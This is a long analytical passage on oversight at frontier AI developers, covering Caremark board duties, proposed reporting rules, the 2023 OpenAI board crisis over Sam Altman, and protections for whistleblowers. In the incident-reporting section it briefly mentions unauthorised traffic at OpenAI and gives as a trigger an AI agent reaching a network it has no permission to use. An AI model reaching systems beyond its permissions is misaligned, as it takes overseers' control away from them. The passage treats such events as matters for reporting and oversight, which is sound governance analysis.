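Directors' duty to seek information comes mainly from the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors can breach this duty by making no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or by consciously ignoring the red flags that their system produces.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, the ice cream case described earlier, made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell's managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The company pointed out that it was subject to food safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because the directors had made no effort of their own to oversee the company's most important risk. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery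 Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that judges have since applied the same principles to a drug developer and a car-parts company.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed everyone on board. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety between the start of the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. The judge, Morgan Zurn, let the shareholders proceed with their claims that the directors had no system for overseeing safety and that they ignored red flags. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

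Model safety is arguably as central to a frontier developer as aircraft safety is to Boeing, especially if the developer's charter commits it to safe AI. But courts are more willing to enforce directors' duty of oversight when a company breaks the law than when it misjudges a business risk. In 2009, a court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor its exposure to risky mortgages. California's frontier AI law makes claims against the largest developers somewhat easier because it requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it.

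Even then, shareholders must show that directors or officers acted in bad faith by knowingly failing to do their duty. Carelessness is not enough. Shareholders suing on the company's behalf must also ask the board to sue first, or show that the board could not decide fairly whether to sue. That requirement ended the claim against Boeing's officers, who knew far more about the aircraft than the directors did.

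The McDonald's case failed too. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery found a valid claim against David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, for allegedly ignoring sexual harassment and taking part in it. On 1 March it dismissed the claims against the directors because the complaint did not show bad faith, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Later that month it dismissed the claim against Fairhurst because the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue him, according to its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*.

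In August 2026 Zurn dismissed a new oversight case against Boeing's directors and officers. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (*Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026) conclude that bad faith is still hard to allege successfully, even after events that make headlines.

These cases also compensate only the company's own losses, so shareholders could recover little if a model harmed many outsiders without hurting the developer's finances.

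### A reporting procedure for a frontier developer

A notification list tells executives in advance what they must report, so they do not have to judge what is material while under pressure to launch. A reasonable list would include these events:

| Event | When directors must hear | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above an agreed size | Two weeks before it starts | Expected capabilities, and the results that would stop the run |
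| A new model, or wider access to an existing one | Seven days before release | Every safety test result, including those that disagree |
| Shorter testing or a looser safety threshold | Before the change takes effect | The reason for the change, and who asked for it |
| An offer of pay, work or investment to an executive from a company negotiating with the developer | Within a day, and before the executive negotiates further | The full terms of the offer |
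| The dismissal or transfer of the head of safety or internal audit | Before anyone tells that person | Management's reasons, followed by the person's own account |

If the test results for a release arrive three days late, the release should move back three days. Helen Toner says OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A list like this would have made it clear that management should tell the directors first.

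Incidents need a different rule, because nobody can report them before they happen. If the reporting period starts only when somebody decides an incident is serious, it may start much too late. At OpenAI in 2026, it would have started in July, about two months after engineers first saw the unauthorised traffic.

The reporting deadline should instead run from when staff first see something on a list of triggers, such as an AI agent reaching a network it has no permission to use. Staff would tell the heads of safety and internal audit within 24 hours. If the two heads could not agree on an explanation within another 14 days, they would report the event to the directors as unexplained. Under this rule, OpenAI's directors would have heard about the traffic by mid-June at the latest. The directors should hear within a day about any event that has already harmed people outside the company.

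The head of safety can work for the chief executive day to day, but needs the right to send papers straight to the safety committee. The committee should have to approve any decision to dismiss that person or cut their pay.

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes them as the third of three "lines", an arrangement that most listed companies use. At a frontier developer, research and product teams in the first line would manage the risks of their own work. Safety, security and legal staff in the second line would help and challenge them. Internal auditors would check both groups' work and could receive reports from whistleblowers.

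Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the studies were not about frontier developers, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Audits also slow work down, which is easiest to justify for releases and major training runs, where a mistake may be hard to reverse.

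Independent directors should also meet regularly without the chief executive, and hear separately from the heads of safety and internal audit. Nasdaq already requires independent directors to meet regularly on their own, even at controlled companies such as Anthropic. At Anthropic, these meetings would not serve their purpose if Dario Amodei were absent but his sister chaired them.

Finally, the company should keep a register of important decisions and objections to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether the company could still undo it, and what happened afterwards. Staff would record everything except the outcome before acting. The register would show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. It should also cover earlier choices that shape a release, such as which tests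 to run and which incidents to class as minor.

### A board paper on a model whose tests disagree

Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than 20% of 50 hacking tasks. Staff give a new model one attempt at each task, and it solves six (12%). An outside evaluator allows ten attempts at each, and the model solves 17 (34%). Attackers can try as often as they like, so the second figure is probably the better guide to the danger. Management prefers the first because the company tested its earlier models the same way.

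In the board paper, management writes that the model solved 12% of the tasks, well below the 20% threshold, and that an outside evaluator also tested it. Both statements are true, but most directors would assume that the evaluator got a similar result. Management left out the evaluator's figure, which is material because it would put the model above the threshold.

The managers may sincerely believe that the outside test was unfair. Macmillan's managers may also have believed the hostile account of another bidder that they gave their board, but a judge found that it served "more to propagandize the board than to enlighten it". A procedure that catches only lies would miss a misleading account that managers believe.

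The notification list requires every test result to be reported, but the same managers compile the results. A meeting without the chief executive helps only if a director thinks to ask about the outside test. The head of safety could send the missing figure directly to the committee, but might agree with management that the two tests are not comparable.

Internal audit is the most likely to catch the omission, provided its staff compare the board paper with the company's testing logs and the evaluator's own report. They only have to notice that the paper leaves out a result and tell the directors before the vote, not decide which test is better. The directors could then require safeguards, ask for another test or accept management's argument. The register would record their choice and their reasons.

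Several controls work better than one only if they can fail separately. If three controls each had a 70% chance of catching an omission and worked independently, all three would miss it only about 3% of the time. If all three relied on the head of safety to object, they would miss it 30% of the time, no better than one control.

### Overload, lawsuits and captured auditors

More reporting can leave directors knowing less, because an important result is easy to miss in a 400-page file. If a developer made ten releases a year and recorded 200 decisions for each, a director who spent five minutes on each decision would need about 167 hours a year. Directors should therefore read only the decisions in which someone overrode or ignored an objection. If those made up 3% of the total, reading them would take five hours, and internal auditors could check a sample of the rest. Managers would be tempted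 to mark objections as accepted to keep them off the directors' list, so the person who objected should have to confirm that the objection was accepted.

Board papers also need a first page in a fixed format that shows each test result beside its threshold and puts disagreements at the top. The full results can go in an appendix for the committee's technical staff.

The worry about lawsuits is more serious. Shareholders can demand board records and use them to build a case. An entry showing that an executive overrode a safety warning would be strong evidence after an accident. Staff who know this may write less, or raise their doubts only in conversation.

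But missing records can hurt directors too. According to the law firm Weil (2021), the court in the 2021 Boeing case thought it reasonable to infer that helpful information did not exist if it was missing from the documents Boeing produced. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore advises boards to document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders. Weil sells this kind of advice, but the ruling supports it. Directors who asked good questions about safety can prove it much more easily if the minutes record those questions.

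Written records will probably still put a developer at some disadvantage when injured outsiders sue. To limit the loss of frankness, the register can record each objection and its answer without a transcript of the discussion. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep objectors' names out of the public summary and judge decision-makers on how they handled the evidence, even when the outcome was bad. An executive who answered a warning carefully in writing would then have a defence that one who ignored it would lack. This is a good reason to keep the register, though some executives may not welcome it.

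Internal auditors can also become too close to the managers they check, as Schuett acknowledges. They work in the same building, may want a job in one of the teams they audit, and may own shares in the developer. The audit committee should therefore choose the head of internal audit, set the audit team's budget, and pay the auditors in cash rather than shares. It could also bar them from moving to a team they have audited within the past two years.

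It is hard to find auditors who are both technically competent and independent. An accountant may not realise that giving a model ten attempts at a hacking task can produce a very different result from giving it one, while a researcher who knows this may be friends with the people being audited. The best solution is a team that includes both kinds of expertise and some members from outside the company. The team will still miss things if management controls the testing logs, so it needs its own access to them.

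## Acting when directors doubt an executive's candour: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

Good reporting rules can reveal that an executive has left something out, but directors must still decide what to do when they no longer believe him. OpenAI's board faced that decision in 2023. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back.

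The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came from outside. Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. Altman heard the news on a video call from a Las Vegas hotel and asked how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

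### The allegations and the replies

Some of the evidence against Altman comes from documents that colleagues wrote before his dismissal in 2023, some from testimony under oath, and some from interviews given months or years later. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and opposing lawyers can question them, so their testimony generally deserves more weight than an interview. The documents written before the dismissal are free of hindsight, though the people who wrote them may have been wrong.

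The main document is a 52-page memo Sutskever sent to the three outside directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo in October 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the forum LessWrong hosts part of his answers as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said the outside directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, and he got most or all of them from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He thought the board should dismiss Altman, and he also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

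| Allegation | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told executives conflicting things and set them against each other | Sutskever's memo; sworn testimony from Sutskever and Murati | Altman testified that he is honest and disagreed with testimony that depicted him otherwise |
| He wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | The memo, with Murati's screenshots; Murati's sworn testimony | The same general denial |
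| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures | Toner's recollection in a 2024 podcast | Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection |
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch or his ownership of the Startup Fund | Toner's recollection | Two later directors said ChatGPT used a model that was already available; OpenAI said his ownership of the fund was temporary |
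| He misled other directors while trying to have Toner removed | Toner's recollection; Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed her removal | Altman's general disagreement with her account |
| Y Combinator, which he once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | The memo, at third hand; press interviews | Altman says Y Combinator never fired him |

The allegation about the safety review is the most serious one with sworn evidence behind it. The Deployment Safety Board checked new models before release, and the model in question was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. According to the memo, Altman had misrepresented the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. But Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had believed Murati without ever speaking to Kwon about it, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical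 importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

In video testimony shown at the trial in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she also said Altman had "undermined" her.

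Her testimony strengthens the allegation, but it does not independently confirm the memo, because she was the memo's source. Several allegations are much stronger evidence than one only if they do not all depend on the same person. Kwon could have confirmed or contradicted her, and the memo listed other people the board could interview. Sutskever could not recall the directors discussing whether to talk to them.

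The memo also differed from the board's public statement in that it was mostly about what Altman told his executives, whereas the statement accused him of a lack of candour towards the board. The outside directors could speak to that from their own experience. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was no single cause, only a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board had not received the information it needed to do its job.

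Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had told the board that the safety body had approved three new GPT-4 features, and that Toner asked for proof and found it had approved only one. Directors can check a claim like that against written approvals, so it is much better evidence than a general impression of dishonesty.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published further material from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) says the documents included Sutskever's memos and material compiled by Dario Amodei. Tech Brew reports that Amodei too concluded that Altman was the problem. Amodei had left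 OpenAI by early 2021, so his criticisms do not depend on Murati's screenshots.

The New Yorker also described a call after the dismissal in which directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call recalled him answering, "I can't change my personality." According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman did not remember saying this but did not deny it. The remark could be an admission, or the exasperation of someone who had just lost his job. thezvi thought the article was mostly fair, but that some of its framing made events look more suspicious than necessary. He also noted that Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputes the article's account of how Altman left Y Combinator.

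Several of Altman's accusers now compete with him. Amodei runs Anthropic, Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. But when Sutskever testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had reasons to protect the company as well as to harm it. He also volunteered weaknesses in his own work, which makes the rest of his testimony easier to believe.

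Two of the most senior people in the company had told the directors that its chief executive could not be trusted. The directors therefore had good grounds to investigate him, but much weaker grounds to dismiss him without an investigation.

### What the Musk trial decided

Most of the sworn testimony comes from Musk's lawsuit, but the court never decided whether Altman had been candid. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission and sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, and the removal of both men.

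After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year time limit, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day, 18 May 2026 (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding that the lawsuit was late (WNYC, 2026, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

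Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would have faced a different question from the board's. It would have decided whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. Altman's honesty mattered because the jury had to choose between his account and Musk's. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

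Musk lost his lawsuit, but neither outcome would have settled whether Altman misled his board. After the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* reported that the dispute was heading to a higher court. An appeal would mainly concern the time limit for suing.

### Why the dismissal lasted less than a week

The directors misjudged how staff would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back.

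Money was part of the reason. Employees expected to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. If an employee planned to sell $2 million of shares and the chance of a sale fell from 90% to 30%, the employee's expected proceeds would fall by $1.2 million.

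Microsoft then made the threat to leave much more credible by offering Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI laboratory and assuring staff that they could follow. Staff who resigned would otherwise have given up their salaries as well as their shares. Now they could expect to continue much the same work under Altman, and their departure would leave OpenAI's board in charge of a company with few employees.

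Financial interest does not explain everyone's behaviour. Altman attributes the support to a shared mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter and testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. In his deposition he said he had not been worried about losing his equity. Murati, who had given Sutskever most of his screenshots, was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志. After two of Altman's main accusers had asked for his return, the remaining directors could hardly persuade others that his dismissal was necessary.

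The board's brief public explanation made its position worse. Employees knew what they might lose, but the directors gave them no example of what Altman had done. The directors may have had decent reasons for this, since details from the memo would have pointed to Murati as its source and a mistaken accusation could have led to a defamation claim. But the board could have said that senior executives had raised concerns and that an outside firm would investigate those concerns by a fixed date.

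An exchange that weekend further damaged the board's standing. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible in principle, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity and not to the survival of its business, but it was very alarming to people whose jobs and savings depended on that business.

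Anthropic also discussed a merger with OpenAI's board, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei had joined a call, that Toner was the director most supportive of the merger, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. The directors were considering a merger with a competitor a day or two after dismissing the chief executive, which made it easier to suspect their motives, even if they only wanted to keep the company running.

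### The WilmerHale review

Altman returned under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one. Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024 and said the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

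The committee's summary has findings that help each side. According to the summary:

- a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had caused the dismissal;
- the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons;
- the board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal";
- the board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond;
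- the board had not acted because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

A reader of the summary cannot tell whether WilmerHale thought Altman had misled the board, thought he had not, or found the evidence inconclusive. The board could have described its reasons accurately and still been wrong about Altman. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" also sets a very high bar, since directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust even if nothing obliges them to.

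The timing also gave Taylor and Summers a strong institutional reason to hope for a mild result. The committee hired WilmerHale 17 days after OpenAI had decided to rehire Altman, and later recommended that the board endorse that decision. A damaging report would have required the new directors to dismiss a man whom nearly all the staff had just brought back. This does not mean that Taylor and Summers were biased, and Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

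OpenAI published only a few paragraphs of the review's findings. thezvi describes disagreement over oral briefings about the review, and shock among staff that the company did not disclose more. OpenAI may have kept the rest private to protect witnesses who had spoken in confidence, but it could still have listed the allegations and said which ones the evidence supported.

The last finding, about safety, was later disputed in public. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" had not been enough to align the company with the public good, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns prompted the dismissal, and that they had found Altman forthcoming. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that candour and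 safety are obviously connected, writing that if Altman can't be trusted, "safety could become a serious issue".

Marcus is right about the connection, but that does not make the finding false. The directors may have worried that they would not hear about a dangerous product, even if they had no particular one in mind. Murati's later testimony concerned a safety review, which makes that worry more reasonable.

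When OpenAI announced the results, it also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, and created more board committees. It appointed three new directors and returned Altman to the board. These changes were useful, but OpenAI did not announce a procedure for investigating its chief executive if directors doubted him again.

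### A procedure for investigating a chief executive

A developer should agree on such a procedure before it needs one, because a chief executive already under suspicion can influence the rules. The procedure below would have prevented most of the mistakes of November 2023.

Outside lawyers should copy the relevant messages, files and approval records before anyone tells the executive about the complaint. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". A copy held by outside lawyers would have dealt with both fears and preserved the evidence.

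**Disinterested directors.** Sutskever was the main complainant, and the memo also accused Altman of undermining him personally. He should have given evidence but taken no part in the decision. But the three outside directors needed his vote for a majority on the six-member board. A standing committee of outside directors with the power to investigate, suspend and dismiss the chief executive would solve this problem if the full board created it in advance.

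Toner also had a personal stake in whether Altman stayed. Weeks earlier, he and Sutskever had discussed asking her to leave the board, after she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that she had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. That tie seems a much weaker conflict of interest than the threat to her seat. If she and Sutskever had both stepped aside, only D'Angelo and McCauley would have been left to decide, which suggests that the board was too small.

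The company's usual lawyers work with the chief executive every day and may need his approval for their next job. In December 2023, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Directors under that kind of pressure need separate lawyers who work only for them and have not advised the executive.

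The committee should put the executive on paid leave for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and ask him not to discuss the inquiry with staff. It should arrange for an interim leader who is not a witness. OpenAI appointed Murati, the source of much of the evidence, and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. The committee should speak to major investors on the first day and try to protect any share sale that staff are counting on.

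Appointing an interim chief executive promptly is not enough by itself to protect a board's credibility. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was leaving immediately and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would stand in for him. It gave no reason and soon reinstated him. The Mint opinion article *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* argues that Nvidia's directors lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's had.

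The executive should receive the allegations in writing and have about a week to reply, with a lawyer's help. Investigators should speak to everyone who saw or heard the disputed event, starting with those who have no stake in the outcome. For the safety-review allegation, they would have needed to interview Murati, Altman and Kwon and read the safety board's records, which might have taken two or three days.

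**Standard of proof.** The committee should first decide whether each alleged event is more likely than not to have happened, and only then whether the executive can stay. The second decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If keeping a dishonest chief executive would do three times as much harm as losing an honest one, dismissal makes sense on those numbers once the chance of dishonesty passes 25%. That is an uncomfortably low threshold for ending someone's career, and directors can easily exaggerate the harm they fear. A threshold that low does support temporary leave, which is much easier to reverse.

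The committee should publish which allegations it considered, which it found true, and why those findings led to its decision. It can leave out names and trade secrets, which it could give to the regulator in a private report.

| Step | Directors in November 2023 | Special committee, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Missed: a disappearing email, though lawyers later had a copy | Largely met: more than 30,000 documents reviewed |
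| Choose disinterested directors | Partly met: three outsiders, but the complainant cast a necessary vote | Partly met: two newcomers, who had joined as part of Altman's return |
| Hire separate counsel | Partly met: the board had advisers but no outside inquiry | Met: WilmerHale |
| Arrange interim leadership | Missed: two interim leaders in three days | Too late: Altman was already back |
| Hear the executive and witnesses | Missed | Partly met: dozens of interviews, but no published reply from Altman to each allegation |
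| Decide the standard of proof | Missed: none announced | Partly met: a ruling on whether removal was mandatory, but none on each allegation |
| Publish the reasons | Missed: a brief statement without examples | Partly met: a short summary |

Sutskever said that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The best argument for rushing is that a powerful executive can use any delay to organise his defence. After his dismissal, Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day, according to the New Yorker. A month of paid leave would have given him more time to prepare.

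OpenAI's board faced that campaign despite acting quickly, and its speed left it without findings, witnesses willing to support it in public, or an interim leader on its side. Altman might still have won after a proper inquiry, but staff would have found it harder to mount an urgent campaign for him while he still had his job and a report was due in a few weeks.

### Relying on one person's honesty

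Toner said in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote for Altman's dismissal again. Asked on the podcast Decoder whether Altman could be trusted, she said her position was already clear. She added that people are in trouble if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people and points of view, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She had told SRF that companies should disclose how they make decisions and let independent auditors check their claims.

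Altman accepts part of this argument. He testified that OpenAI's founders did not think any one person should control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), "no matter how good their intents are". His preferred safeguard is competition, and he told Raj Shamani that the world is much better off with several AI developers taking somewhat different approaches. Competition can stop one developer from dominating the others, but it does not help a board find out whether its chief executive is telling the truth.

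Sutskever is more pessimistic about who will end up in charge. He said in his deposition that the person who controls such an AI will most likely be skilled at using power, and that it would be very hard for "a saint" to reach that position. If he is right, choosing a better chief executive will help less than Altman's critics might hope, and Toner's case for outside checks is stronger. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, wants the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

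The events of 2023 are also an objection to Toner's argument, because OpenAI already had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board with no duty to maximise profit could dismiss the chief executive, and did. The structure failed because staff and Microsoft had more practical power than the directors, and because the directors had not gathered enough evidence to persuade them. Toner's reforms would have helped with the evidence. An outside auditor with access to the safety board's records could have told the directors which GPT-4 features that board had approved, so nobody would have had to decide whether to believe Altman.

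## Protecting staff who report

OpenAI's directors heard the main allegations against Altman from two of his senior colleagues, not from an auditor or a regulator. Staff run the safety tests, read the internal messages and can see what a board paper leaves out, so they are often the only people who know that an executive's account is wrong. Even Sutskever, a director and co-founder, feared what Altman would do if Altman learned of the memo, and an engineer two years into the job has more to fear and fewer people to turn to for help.

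### What keeps staff quiet

Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, over several years. Staff who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested shares. Going by NPR's estimate, Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an average of about $44 million each, though early employees hold far more than recent ones. If an engineer has $5 million of unvested shares and thinks that reporting a concern carries a 20% risk of dismissal, the expected cost of reporting is $1 million. The engineer bears that cost alone, while most of the benefit of a safer model goes to strangers.

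Confidentiality terms stop staff from revealing company information. Non-disparagement clauses go further and forbid criticism, even if it is true and relies only on public facts.

Immigration rules make dismissal worse for foreign staff. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A report can also endanger a spouse's career, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

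Loyalty is harder for a law to address. A report that delays a release costs an engineer's friends money as well, and someone who believes their employer is the most careful developer may worry that a public complaint will help a less careful competitor.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Business Insider reported that a Californian employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

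The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman apologised the day after the Vox report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and he wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

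Vox then published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Hasnain quotes a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that required departing staff with vested units to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers that gave the company holding OpenAI's equity sweeping powers over staff's shares.

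Altman may well have signed long legal papers without studying them. Kwon's letter is harder to explain, because it stated the condition in one plain sentence. By Kwon's own account, the team had also known about the problem for weeks before Vox made it public.

By 23 May OpenAI had told former employees in writing that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported, and promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork. Press coverage led to these changes within six days, without an order from a court or regulator, but the terms had already been in place for about five years.

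### The "right to warn" letter and the developers' response

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to:

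- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening critics' vested equity;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in March 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that anyone bound by one could reveal it and raise safety concerns. Its October 2024 safety policy gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. Google and Meta have relied mostly on company-wide codes of conduct written with ordinary misconduct in mind. xAI's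 August 2025 risk framework mentioned protection for employees who report imminent threats to public safety to the government. No developer appears to have accepted the letter's fourth request.

A company that writes its own policy also decides what counts as retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages remaining staff from reporting, which seems likely.

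### Who the law protects

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has added to the state's general protection for employees who report violations of the law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since August 2026. Two American securities laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, protect people who report fraud. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill still before the U.S. Senate, would be the first federal law written for AI workers.

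| Law | Who is covered | Which danger counts | To whom one may report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | All employees for broken laws; only those who handle serious safety risks for other dangers; no contractors | Broken laws, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Damages, court orders and legal fees; a state fine of up to $10,000 |
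| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants and shareholders; also relatives and colleagues who could suffer | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The company's own channel or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation under national law; the employer must justify the treatment |
| US securities law | Staff of listed companies and their contractors; anyone who reports to the SEC | Fraud and breaches of securities rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor; for Dodd-Frank, the SEC | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled under Dodd-Frank; possible rewards |
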